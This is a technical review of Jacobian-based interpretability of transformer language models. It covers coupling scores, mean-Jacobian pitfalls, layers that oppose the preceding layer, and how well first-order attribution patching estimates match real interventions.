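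One of the strongest connections in the 410-million-parameter model links two features that both activate just before the "'t" of a negative contraction, on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn". Its entry in G reaches about 0.40, while the average absolute value for the median pair of features is about 0.0007. In one example, the input feature's activation peaks at 19.4 and the output feature's at 6.2. Both peaks appear to be on the same token. If they are, the linear prediction is that removing the input feature would lower the output feature's activation by 7.7, more than enough to switch it off.

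A feature's activation does not reliably indicate how strong its connections are. In a sample of 10,000 tokens from the smallest model, the entries of G mostly had correlations of around 0.1 with the activations of the features they connect.

The sparser Jacobian makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. At moderate values of λ, around 0.5 for the largest model and 1 for the smallest, the SAEs preserved the language model's performance slightly less well than ordinary SAEs. At higher values the quality fell, almost entirely in the SAE for the MLP's output. Automatic ratings of the features' interpretability stayed about the same. In a test on the smallest model, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty added less than a tenth to the time needed to train two.

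G omits whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct, so a complete account of the MLP's response would also need the reconstruction error. Singular vectors together reproduce the whole matrix. But SAE features stay the same across texts, so one can follow a single connection through a corpus. They also have a fixed sign and come from real activations, so a high gain along an unused direction has little influence on them.

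Farnik and colleagues tested how well the derivatives in G predict the effect of a finite change by lowering one input feature's activation by 1, from a median of 2.5. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the size of the output feature's change was close to the derivative. This is encouraging, but most entries of G are near zero, so much of the agreement is between a near-zero derivative and almost no change. Nearly all the failures were pairs with a near-zero derivative and a large change, often because the output feature switched off. A 2.3% failure rate would mean about 24 failures among a token's 1,024 entries, and the number of connections that matter may not be much larger.

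The published implementation handles one plain MLP at a time and leaves out attention. Farnik and colleagues expect an extension to gated MLPs to be fairly easy. In the formula for G, the gated MLP's Jacobian would replace the three factors between E and D.

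## Comparing Jacobians across tokens, contexts and layers

A Jacobian describes a block's local behavior at one input. To claim that a block generally amplifies some direction, or that two blocks perform related computations, an analyst has to compare Jacobians from different texts, tokens or layers. The conclusion depends on the similarity measure and on how high unrelated matrices would score on it.

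### Spectra, subspaces and coupling

The easiest way to compare Jacobians is by their singular values alone, but these don't specify the input or output directions they apply to. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) has the same singular values, 2 and 1, as the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), even though it doubles changes in the first input number rather than the second.

Subspace overlap compares the directions. Let R and R′ be two Jacobians without the skip connection, and let the columns of V and V′ be their K leading input directions. The overlap is

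‖VᵀV′‖²_F/K

Like self-alignment, it runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. The same formula works for the output directions U and U′. However, two Jacobians can share both subspaces and still connect the inputs to the outputs differently.

The coupling score that Aubry and colleagues introduced takes this pairing into account. It applies R to the leading input directions of R′ and reads the result along the leading output directions of R′:

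A = U′ᵀRV′

If R′ has the same leading directions as R, paired in the same way, A is a diagonal matrix containing R's own K largest gains. Let S be that diagonal matrix. The score is

c = 1 − ‖A − S‖_F/(σ₁ + … + σ_K)

where σ₁, …, σ_K are R's gains.

For example, let R act on a stream of four numbers by doubling the first, keeping the second and setting the other two to zero. With K = 2, five possible matrices R′ compare with it as follows:

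| R′ | Input overlap | Output overlap | Coupling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same directions as R, gains twice as large | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First number written to the second with gain 2, second to the first with gain 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.05 |
| R with its sign reversed | 1 | 1 | −0.49 |
| Same inputs as R, outputs written to the third and fourth numbers | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Inputs and outputs both in the third and fourth numbers | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

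In the second row, A is [[0, 1], [2, 0]]. Its distance from S is √10 ≈ 3.16, and dividing by the sum of the gains, 3, gives 1.05. The first three rows have the same subspace overlap but different coupling scores.

The score also works well when gains are close together. Individual singular vectors are then unstable, but rotating them within their shared plane hardly changes A. Inconveniently, swapping R and R′ can change the score, because it uses the gains of R but only the directions of R′.

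### What unrelated Jacobians score

The last row of the table shows a more serious difficulty. Two Jacobians with nothing in common score 0.25, which is higher than the score for two that share both subspaces but pair the directions differently. When A is zero, the score is

1 − √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/(σ₁ + … + σ_K)

For K equal gains, unrelated matrices would score 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 at K = 10 and 0.95 at K = 410, a tenth of the stream dimension of Llama 3.1 8B. A high score can therefore reflect gains of similar size instead of shared directions. Aubry and colleagues typically divide by the sum of the gains, but their definition also allows dividing by the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give unrelated matrices a score of zero.

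The chance level for subspace overlap is K/d, the same as for self-alignment. Overlap above this level shows that two Jacobians share structure, but that structure could come from the architecture rather than from training.

The choice of baseline matters most when comparing Jacobians of the same layer, because the layer's weights are the same for every input. Take a ReLU MLP with random weights, in which half the neurons are active at any input. At two unrelated inputs, about a quarter of the neurons are active both times, and each of them contributes the same rank-one matrix to both Jacobians. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, flattened into vectors, is therefore about 0.5. For two MLPs with independent random weights, it would be about zero. An analyst who compared a trained layer only with random matrices could mistake this effect of shared weights for something the model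 had learned, so an untrained copy of the network is also needed as a baseline.

### Coupling in trained language models

Aubry and colleagues studied more than 30 language models from over eight organisations, with prompts from six benchmark data sets. Computing Jacobians takes a lot of memory, so for these experiments they used a smaller set of prompts and lower-precision versions of some models.

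To compare layers, they followed the last token of a prompt and computed A for pairs of blocks. One example covers blocks 9 to 16 on the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is". In trained models, A was close to diagonal even when the two Jacobians came from different blocks. In untrained models, this happened only when they compared a block with itself.

Same-token Jacobians of different tokens were strongly coupled. Cross-token Jacobians that shared an input or output token were also coupled, but the strength varied from pair to pair. Untrained models generally showed neither effect. However, each comparison used two randomly chosen layers, which in an untrained model would usually have independent weights. The control therefore doesn't measure how similar a single untrained layer's Jacobians are across tokens.

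The diagonal patterns are good evidence of shared directions because they don't depend on how the score is normalised. However, the plots show the absolute values of A's entries, so we can't tell from them whether two blocks respond to a change in the same way or in opposite ways.

In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, the average coupling score for the ten leading directions was generally low at the start of training and rose until the last checkpoint, at step 143,000. By then, neighbouring layers were the most strongly coupled. If the leading gains also became more even during training, some of the rise could come from the normalisation.

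Li and Papyan had already found shared directions across depth in image classifiers. The language models differ in that their top singular values follow no consistent trend with depth.

Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling explains why engineers can often merge or remove blocks with little loss of performance. This is plausible, since blocks that respond to the same changes in the same way may be partly redundant. However, the researchers did not test the explanation by merging or removing blocks.

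### Does coupling improve performance?

For each model, Aubry and colleagues averaged the last token's coupling score over all pairs of layers, with K equal to a tenth of the stream dimension. They compared this average with the model's score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on several benchmarks. In a linear fit, coupling accounted for 80% of the variance in benchmark scores (R² = 0.8). The relation held for other choices of K, and benchmark scores were more strongly related to coupling than to parameter count, number of layers or stream dimension.

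This correlation could have several other explanations. The first is training. Pythia's coupling and accuracy both rise as training continues. The Pythia models in the study were trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and score between 33 and 39 on the leaderboard, while Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion and scores 62. More or better training data could raise both coupling and performance without either affecting the other. Comparing coupling with model size does not rule this out.

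The choice of K may also contribute to the correlation. The models' stream dimensions range from 768 to 8,192, so K ranges from about 77 to 819. For unrelated Jacobians with equal gains, the usual normalisation would give a score of 0.89 at the smallest K and 0.97 at the largest. Wider models also tend to do better on benchmarks. Repeating the analysis with a score that is zero for unrelated matrices would show how much of the correlation comes from this dependence on width.

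The effective sample is also smaller than the number of models. An R² of 0.8 and the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹ imply roughly 25 models, but many of the models studied belong to families such as Llama 2 and CodeLlama. Members of these families share much of their training data and design, so they are not independent observations.

A second experiment used three small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with different rates of stochastic depth, a technique that randomly skips blocks during training. Coupling on the training images predicted accuracy on the test images with an R² of 0.93. But the data points are checkpoints taken every 50 epochs from only three training runs, and both coupling and accuracy rose during training.

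A prompt phrase meant to improve reasoning had mixed effects on coupling. When Aubry and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to school mathematics problems, coupling rose in the Llama models, fell in Phi-2, and rose in some layers of the Gemma models but fell in others.

To test whether coupling affects performance, researchers could train otherwise identical models with the same data and computing budget, rewarding coupling in some and penalising it in others. If performance rose and fell with coupling, coupling would be more than a by-product of good training.

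### The same layer at different inputs

Anyone who wants to compute a layer's Jacobian once and reuse it needs to know how much it changes between texts. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compares 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each Jacobian is the derivative of the last token's output with respect to that token's own input.

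They first plotted the normalised singular values, which had very similar profiles across inputs. To compare directions, they then used the score

‖(UΣ)ᵀ(U′Σ′)‖_*/(‖Σ‖_F‖Σ′‖_F)

Here U and U′ contain the m leading output directions, Σ and Σ′ contain the matching gains, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to directions with large gains.

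For unrelated prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about clouds, it was more consistent across layers and about 0.5 in the middle. Three other models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave similar results. Skifstad and colleagues also mixed code with Japanese text or with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Similarity was higher within each type of text than between types, though some remained between types.

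These scores can depend on whether the Jacobian includes the skip connection. Skifstad and colleagues include both skip connections in the block, so they measured J = I + R, whereas Aubry and colleagues measured R. The identity matrix has no leading direction of its own, but adding it to R can change the leading directions. Suppose two residual Jacobians respond to the same input direction v and produce outputs in perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂, both also perpendicular to v. For m = 1, their similarity is 0. If their gains are small, adding the skip connection turns the leading output directions towards (u₁ + v)/√2 and (u₂ + v)/√2, and the similarity rises to 0.5. If the two Jacobians instead share an output direction and have perpendicular input directions, adding the skip connection lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.5.

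The skip connection can therefore raise or lower the score, and a score of 0.8 for J can't be converted into a score for R. The difference between the two scores should be small in layers where R is much larger than the identity. Computing both from the same matrices would show the difference directly and require almost no extra computation.

A single strong direction can also dominate the similarity score. If two Jacobians each have one gain of 10 and nine gains of 1, their similarity is about 0.92 even if they share only the leading output direction. A score of 0.8 can therefore occur when only one or two directions are stable.

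Chance similarity is also higher for this score than for subspace overlap, because the score sums cosines instead of their squares. With 64 equal gains in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, chance similarity is about 0.14, compared with 0.03 for subspace overlap. Skifstad and colleagues included random orthogonal matrices as a baseline but not an untrained network, so some of the similarity could come from the layer's fixed weights.

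Most importantly, the score doesn't depend on input directions. In the four-number example, a matrix that took the third and fourth numbers as input and added to the first two with the same gains as R would have a similarity of 1 with R, even though changing any single number would affect the output of only one of the two matrices. The results support the claim that a layer's strongest responses point in similar directions across texts, especially early and late in the model. Reusing a Jacobian to predict the response to a particular change also requires stable input directions.

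### Where one layer writes and the next one reads

Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average overlap was 0.016 for J, which is the chance level, and 0.019 for R. In Gemma 4 E4B, the average overlap for J was below chance. Both models had a higher overlap at the last layer, 0.068 in Llama and 0.050 in Gemma.

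OLMo 3 7B was an exception. Its overlap for R was exactly at chance before training and rose to an average of 0.060 by the end of training. In layers 6 to 14 it reached 0.09 to 0.15, which is six to nine times chance but still far from a complete match. Training can therefore produce some coordination between neighbouring blocks, although Llama had no such peak in its middle layers.

Near-chance overlap is compatible with strong coupling between neighbouring layers, because coupling compares the input directions of one layer with the input directions of another, and outputs with outputs. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the outputs of one layer with the inputs of the next. If every layer had the same residual Jacobian R = g·uvᵀ, with gain g and u perpendicular to v, all the layers would be perfectly coupled for K = 1, but the overlap between one layer's output direction and the next layer's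 input direction would be zero.

The conflict is with an argument that Aubry and colleagues build on coupling. They observed that the length of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth in most trained models. To explain this, they assume that all layers share the same directions and gains, and also that the input directions coincide with the output directions. In that case R = USUᵀ, and after L layers the stream is

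x_L = (1 + s₁)ᴸ(u₁·x₀)u₁ + (1 + s₂)ᴸ(u₂·x₀)u₂ + …

where x₀ is the initial stream and s₁, s₂, … are the gains. Each component then grows exponentially. With a gain of 0.5, a stream that starts along u₁ becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as long after ten layers.

If the output direction u is instead perpendicular to the input direction v, each layer adds the same amount, because no layer responds to what the previous ones added. After ten layers, a stream of length one along v becomes v + 5u, with a length of only 5.1. Perfect coupling alone therefore doesn't produce exponential growth.

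The measurements in Llama don't support the extra assumption. If input and output directions coincided and every layer shared them, the overlap between neighbouring layers and R's self-alignment would both be 1. The measured overlap was 0.019, and the self-alignment stayed below about 0.20. These values come from averaged Jacobians of isolated blocks, so they don't rule out a closer match in real contexts. Aubry and colleagues define a second matrix, V′ᵀRU′, that an analyst could use to check this on their own Jacobians.

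The paths that tokens follow through the layers are also far from the ideal case, in which the residual stream grows along one shared direction. Aubry and colleagues measured the paths' straightness by rescaling every layer's update to length one, adding the updates up, and dividing the number of layers by the length of the sum. A straight path scores 1, and L perpendicular updates score √L, or 5.7 for 32 layers. The average was 6.54 for untrained models and 4.25 for trained ones, so training does make the paths straighter. In a model with 32 layers, however, a score of 4.25 would mean an average cosine of only about 0.025 between the updates of different layers.

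### What an average Jacobian hides

Averaging many Jacobians gives one matrix per layer, which is convenient to store and analyse, but this matrix may resemble none of the originals. Suppose a block has a different rank-one residual Jacobian in each of N texts, uᵢvᵢᵀ, with a gain of 1. If the N input directions are perpendicular to each other, and the N output directions are too, the average is

R̄ = (u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_Nv_Nᵀ)/N

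This mean Jacobian has rank N, and all its non-zero gains are 1/N. For 1,000 texts, its effective rank is 1,000 and its largest gain is 0.001, although the block responds to only one direction in each text, with a gain of 1. If a block responds with opposite signs in two texts, the mean Jacobian can be zero.

Averaging can also distort the spectrum when all texts share the same directions. Ostrow and colleagues prove this for Jacobians that assign the same gains to these directions in a random order. With gains of 4, 2 and 1, each Jacobian has a condition number of 4. Averaging over all possible orders gives every direction a gain of 2.33, so the condition number falls to 1.

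They then examined real Jacobians from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. For each model, they computed 768 matrices from 96 texts, including code, poems, contracts, recipes and Wikipedia articles in six languages. They compared the mean Jacobian with the individual ones by projecting the 100 largest singular values, and the matching input and output directions, into two dimensions. They concluded from these plots that the mean can behave very differently from the individual Jacobians.

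Each of these matrices covers the blocks from the middle of the model to the end, and describes the effect of one token on the next. The Jacobian of a single block can vary less. The same-token Jacobian J also includes an identity term, which averaging leaves unchanged. The experiment therefore gives reason for caution about mean Jacobians of single blocks, but does not measure how misleading they are.

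Ostrow and colleagues also show what survives averaging. For an input direction v, their context coherence is the length of the average response divided by the average length of the individual responses. When the average is over texts alone, the largest gain of the mean Jacobian is the highest value, over all directions, of

(average length of the response) × (context coherence)

A direction that always produces the same response has a coherence of 1. If it produces perpendicular responses of equal length in 1,000 texts, its coherence is about 0.03, and the response nearly disappears from the mean Jacobian. A direction can have high coherence even if the block rarely responds to it. In the rank-one example, v₁ has a coherence of 1, although the block responds to it in only one of N texts.

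The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is a multi-layer Jacobian matrix averaged over prompts. For each input token, the average includes the effect on the final streams of that token and all later tokens. Multiplying a token's stream by this matrix, then applying the final normalisation and the unembedding, gives a ranked list of words that the stream tends to make the model produce, now or later. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix this general tendency with that prompt's particular use of a concept, and averaging is meant to isolate the tendency. The lens therefore summarises the typical effect of many blocks in sequence and can't show what any one of them does in a given text.

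In a single block, averaging makes the skip connection more prominent. The mean of J is I + R̄, and R̄ shrinks if the residual Jacobians differ between texts. In the rank-one example with 1,000 texts, each R has a Frobenius norm of 1, but R̄ has a norm of only 0.03, so the mean Jacobian is closer to the identity than the Jacobian for any single text. This could contribute to the high self-alignment that Fernando and Guitchounts found for J in late layers, since they computed it from mean Jacobians.

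Averaging Jacobians across texts could also hide coordination between neighbouring layers. Suppose that in each of 1,000 texts, one layer writes to a single direction and the next layer reads from that same direction, but the direction is different in every text. Both mean Jacobians then contain all 1,000 directions. If a direction's strength in one layer is unrelated to its strength in the next, the 64 strongest directions of the two mean Jacobians would overlap by only about 0.064, even though the layers match perfectly in every text. Computing the overlap for each text and then averaging would avoid this.

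A simple ratio shows how well a mean represents its members:

‖R̄‖²_F/(average of ‖Rᵢ‖²_F)

The ratio is 1 if all the residual Jacobians are identical and about 1/N if they are unrelated. Computing it requires only the running sum used for the mean and a running total of the squared norms. For the random ReLU MLP described earlier, the ratio would be about 0.5 over many unrelated inputs, so a trained layer with a ratio of 0.5 may be no more consistent across texts than an untrained one.

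## Testing what the Jacobian says about a block's function

Suppose the leading direction of a block's residual Jacobian has a gain of 30, and its output decodes to words for bridges. This shows only how the block responds to very small changes at one operating point, not that the block's function is to write about bridges. To support a claim about function, an analyst has to change the running model and check whether the prediction holds.

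### From a direction to a tested claim

Take an input direction v with a gain of 30 and an output direction u. A test could go as follows:

1. Write down the prediction before running anything. Here, adding δ = 0.1v to the last token's stream should change what the block adds by a vector of length 3 along u, and should raise the score of "bridge".
2. Make the change, rerun the block in its real context and subtract the original output. Compare the difference with Rδ in both length and direction, then repeat with −δ and with larger changes.
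3. Do the same with random directions of equal length.
4. Let the remaining blocks run and measure the model's prediction.
5. Repeat on other texts, including some where the claim predicts no effect.

Random directions show how unusual the response is, since a block with one very high gain can still respond weakly to most changes.

Random directions are a lenient control, however, because ordinary text rarely moves the residual stream along them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) add a stricter control in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They average the differences between 30 randomly paired activations to get a direction that reflects how real activations vary but does not represent a shared concept. They also rotate the activation towards each test direction, instead of adding the direction to it, to keep the activation's length the same.

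An analyst can also remove the stream's component along a direction, or swap its components along two directions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes all three kinds of edit for directions taken from averaged Jacobians.

If step 4 measures the outcome with KL divergence, a tiny value after a tiny change doesn't show that the model is insensitive. KL divergence is a common measure of how far a predicted distribution has moved, but its first derivative is zero at the original input, as *Jacobian Scopes* points out, so it grows with the square of a small change. The difference between two tokens' scores avoids this problem.

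| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rδ matches small changes but not large ones | The Jacobian is correct, but the claim holds only locally |
| Random directions produce equally large responses | The direction is not special |
| The block responds as predicted, but the model's prediction doesn't change | Later blocks ignore or counteract the response |
| The prediction holds for one text only | The direction depends on context |

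### Layers that partly reverse the preceding layer

Patrawala and colleagues provide the fullest example of combining observation, intervention and Jacobians. They compared the vectors that consecutive layers add to a token's stream. Over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between these vectors averaged about −0.2, so on average they partly opposed each other. If layers simply built on each other's output, the vectors would be roughly perpendicular or point in similar directions. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

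The pattern appeared in the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and visible by 21%, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

A cosine of −0.2 is large in 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between independent random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.016. Layer outputs are not spread evenly over those dimensions, so the study also compared *a* from one token with *b* from another. These cosines averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. This rules out the explanation that one layer always adds the same vector and the next always subtracts it, because the cosines between different tokens would then also be clearly negative.

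Patrawala and colleagues tested whether *a* causes the opposition by adding α*a* to the next layer's input, with α ranging from −1 (removing *a*) to 1 (doubling it). They then measured the cosine between *a* and the next layer's new output. The opposition grew almost linearly with α. At α = −1 the cosine became positive, most strongly in early layers, so the next layer partly replaced the missing *a*.

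This replacement need not be a separate mechanism. Suppose a and b both have length 1, the cosine between them is −0.2, and each unit of α changes the component of the next layer's output along a by −0.3. Removing a then moves that component from −0.2 to 0.1. A single linear response can therefore look like correction when a is present and compensation when a is removed.

The intervention is good evidence that the next layer responds to a. Because the reported test scales only a, it does not show that the layer responds differently to a than to any other change of equal length. Scaling random vectors and the contributions of earlier layers would test this. The correction also began to weaken beyond α = 2, so the slope near zero overstates how strongly the layer would counteract a very large edit.

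### What the next layer cancels and what it reinforces

The next layer could shrink every part of the vector a equally, or it could cancel some parts and keep others. To find out which, Patrawala and colleagues computed the next layer's residual Jacobian R and took the eigenvectors of (R + Rᵀ)/2. This symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors and determines δᵀRδ, which is negative when the response opposes the change δ. If a change lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the layer multiplies its component along that eigenvector by 1 + λ.

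| Eigenvalue λ | Component along the same direction after the layer |
|---|---|
| −1 | Zero |
| 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | Half as large again |

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, compared with about half for a large random Gaussian matrix. The study then selected the fifty eigenvectors along which *a* had its largest components, in each of 50 cases where the layers opposed each other (cosine below −0.1) and 50 where they did not. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5 in the opposing cases, and near 0 in the others. Uniform shrinkage would have produced a single cluster, so the two clusters in the opposing cases are evidence that the next layer treats different parts of *a* differently.

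The evidence covers only a small part of a. The fifty directions hold a little over 15% of its squared length, and even in a random vector, the fifty largest of 4,096 components hold about 10%. Dividing aᵀRa by the squared length of a would summarise the whole vector. The result is the average eigenvalue, weighted by how much of a lies along each eigenvector, and computing it takes only one forward-mode product.

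An eigenvalue of −1 in the symmetric matrix also doesn't guarantee that the layer erases the change. Suppose R has rows (0, −2) and (0, 0). The symmetric matrix then has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and (0.71, 0.71) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1. R maps this vector to (−1.41, 0), so with the skip connection the change becomes (−0.71, 0.71). It has turned by 90 degrees and kept its length. This matters in Llama, where Fernando and Guitchounts's figures suggest that R is strongly non-normal. A layer fully cancels a change q only if Rq = −q, which an analyst can check directly.

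### Rejected proposals or something simpler

Patrawala and colleagues interpret these results with a "propose-and-reject" hypothesis, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has gathered more context, removes the wrong ones. In the number 1,808,202, for example, a layer processing the final "202" might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove two of them.

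Some of their observations fit this account. Opposition was more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, than on words such as "sustainability". It also became more frequent later in a text, with about one more opposing pair of layers per 1,000 tokens. But the study did not test the hypothesis, and neither observation identifies a feature that one layer added and the next removed.

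Patrawala and colleagues find that a simpler explanation of the opposition, based on normalisation, is insufficient. In a pre-normalised sublayer, the input contains no information about the length of the stream, so the output might be too large and the next layer might trim the excess. But the opposition persists in OLMo 2, which normalises sublayer outputs instead of inputs, and trimming alone would not explain why the next layer reinforces some directions.

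General damping is harder to exclude. If a layer opposes most changes to its input, as the many negative eigenvalues suggest, it will oppose part of the preceding layer's output whether the candidates are good or bad. In the cases without opposition, the main components of a had eigenvalues near zero, which is evidence against damping as a complete explanation. However, those cases may come disproportionately from later layers. Comparing a with random vectors at the same layer and token would be more informative.

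The opposition could also remove noise. Models may store more features than the stream has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with each other. Theory predicts that a network computing with such features must suppress the interference while preserving the features. On this account, the next layer should oppose changes along feature directions less than other changes. Propose-and-reject instead predicts strong opposition to particular features, which should change with the context. An experimenter could edit the text so that a different candidate becomes correct, then check whether the cancelled direction switches. Under propose-and-reject, blocking the cancellation should also push the model towards the wrong candidate.

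### A copying head before and after saturation

Even an exact Jacobian can fail to reveal the rule a block follows. One example is a hand-built attention head that copies a number from whichever earlier token has a matching label. Token A has label 1 and carries the number 5, and token B has label −1 and carries the number 2. The current token has label q, and its attention score for each earlier token is β × q × that token's label. For simplicity, the head attends only to A and B, and there is no normalisation.

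With q = 1, the head should copy from A. The constant β sets how sharply it chooses.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on A | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| Attention weight on B | 0.269 | 0.00005 |
| Output | 4.19 | 5.00 |
| Derivative with respect to A's number | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| Derivative with respect to A's label | 0.295 | 0.0007 |
| Derivative with respect to q | 0.590 | 0.0014 |
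| Predicted change when q goes from 1 to −1 | −1.18 | −0.003 |
| Actual change when q goes from 1 to −1 | −1.39 | −3.00 |

At β = 0.5, the Jacobian shows both the copying and the dependence on the labels. At β = 5, the value path shows the copying even more clearly, but the derivatives along the query and key paths almost vanish because the softmax derivative is close to zero when one token has nearly all the weight. Ranking directions by gain would therefore put q near the bottom, even though q determines which number the head copies and reversing it has about 1,100 times the predicted effect.

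A finite test reveals the rule only if the step is large enough. Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 changes the output by just 0.02, and the weights become equal only at q = 0. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a token with a small attention weight w gains substantial weight only once its score changes by about log(1/w). For token B, w is about 0.000045, so log(1/w) is about 10, the gap between the two scores at q = 1.

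Comparing Jacobians across inputs also gives strong evidence for the matching rule, although neither matrix contains it. At q = −1, the derivative is close to 1 for B's number and close to 0 for A's, so the large derivative moves from A's number to B's as the label changes.

An MLP neuron on a flat part of its activation function behaves similarly. A GELU neuron with an input of −3 has a slope of −0.012. If a change in the residual stream raises that input to 2, the first-order estimate from the Jacobian at −3 is that the neuron's activation falls by 0.06. Instead, the neuron switches on and its activation rises by 1.96.

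### Plateaus across many layers

The model as a whole behaves similarly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the residual stream after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output barely changed within certain regions but changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries sharpened with training. A path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, but hundreds or thousands of MLP gates changed sign along it. Counting these sign changes is therefore a poor way to predict where the output will change.

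Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied the shape of these plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They perturbed the stream at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measured the response at the second-to-last layer. For two directions and mixtures of them, they measured how far the activation had to rotate before the response crossed a threshold, then fitted an exponent p to these angles. If a Jacobian described the response, the response's squared length would be a quadratic function of the perturbation, which corresponds to p = 2.

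Random directions gave p close to 2, while directions that separated concepts, such as masculine from feminine wording, gave about 2.3. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5% larger than either direction alone to cross the threshold. The difference is modest, but it suggests that some directions have a special role in the model that no single quadratic formula can capture.

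These experiments span most of the model, and plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement, so a single block's response may be much closer to linear.

### First-order estimates against real interventions

The largest body of evidence on how derivatives fail comes from patching, which measures how important a head or neuron is. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a contrasting text and reruns the rest of the model. Attribution patching estimates the result by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient, which is the same approximation as Jδ, applied to a single number at the end of the model.

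An early comparison in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and actual effects (R² = 0.27). The estimates were typically about twice as large as the actual effects. For one outlying connection, the actual response levelled off as the change grew, while the linear estimate kept rising.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) examined the opposite error, in which attribution patching misses important components. In Pythia 12B, many of the missed components were queries and keys that could change the attention weights substantially, as in the copying head. The estimates also failed when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancelled its effect through later layers, because a small error in either effect could then make the estimated total far too small.

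A different problem is that the Jacobian can miss the effect of redundant inputs. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attention head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two tokens' scores leaves the output at 1, because the weight moves to the other token, but removing both changes the output to 0. The derivative with respect to each score is zero, which matches the result of removing one score at a time, so comparing the response with Jδ exposes the problem only if the experimenter removes both scores together.

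Much of the error can arise after the component under study. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the final score as a function of that neuron. The final score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A test of a block's Jacobian should therefore measure both the block's own output and the model's prediction. If the change in the block's output matches Rδ but the change in the final score does not match what its gradient predicts, the error arises in the later blocks.

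First-order estimates can still be useful for ranking. *Jacobian Scopes* compared gradient scores with the effect of removing input tokens, which is a large intervention. Its methods based on the whole predicted distribution outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 model and dataset combinations. This result only compares gradient methods with each other and does not measure how accurately any of them predicts the size of an effect.

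### Larger steps, paths and exact measurements

The saturated copying head, with q going from 1 to −1, shows what the main repairs do:

| Estimate | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting point | −0.003 |
| Gradient plus second-order correction | −0.03 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | −15 |
| Average of ten gradients along the path | −2.99 |
| Recomputed softmax, then gradient | −3.00 |
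| Actual change | −3.00 |

As a fix, Kramár and colleagues proposed recomputing the softmax to get the exact new attention weights and using a gradient only for what follows. For all the queries and keys in a model, this takes less computation than two forward passes. The result is exact here because the output depends linearly on the attention weights. To address cancellation, they repeat the backward pass with a different layer's gradient set to zero each time, then average the absolute values of the estimates.

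Edin and colleagues address redundancy by flattening the softmax during the backward pass, so that the gradient approximates the effect of changing several scores together. Single-component patching instead measures the effect of changing one component alone. In tests by Zhang and Wang, the flattened-softmax method estimated the effects of single heads significantly less accurately than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

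Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path, as in the table, so they catch a steep section that the gradient at the starting point misses. The result depends on the number of points. In the copying head, using just two gradients, at q = 0.5 and q = −0.5, would give only −0.40. The midpoint gradient overshoots badly there because the curve is steepest at the midpoint, but it can work well in smoother cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that midpoint gradients came close to the effect of replacing a whole activation. Freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of that effect, so saturated attention had little influence on it.

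*EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one designed to avoid flat regions. On a task about countries and their capitals, it kept 0.8% of a model's connections and scored 83%. Gradients averaged along a straight path scored 75%, and single gradients scored 44%. On subject–verb agreement, the two path methods differed by at most three percentage points.

Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the final score. Computing this term takes one additional backward pass. If the change is too large for a single correction, they divide it into steps and apply the correction to each one. The table gives the average error for the five most influential components, as a percentage of the range of actual effects.

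| Model and task | First-order | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
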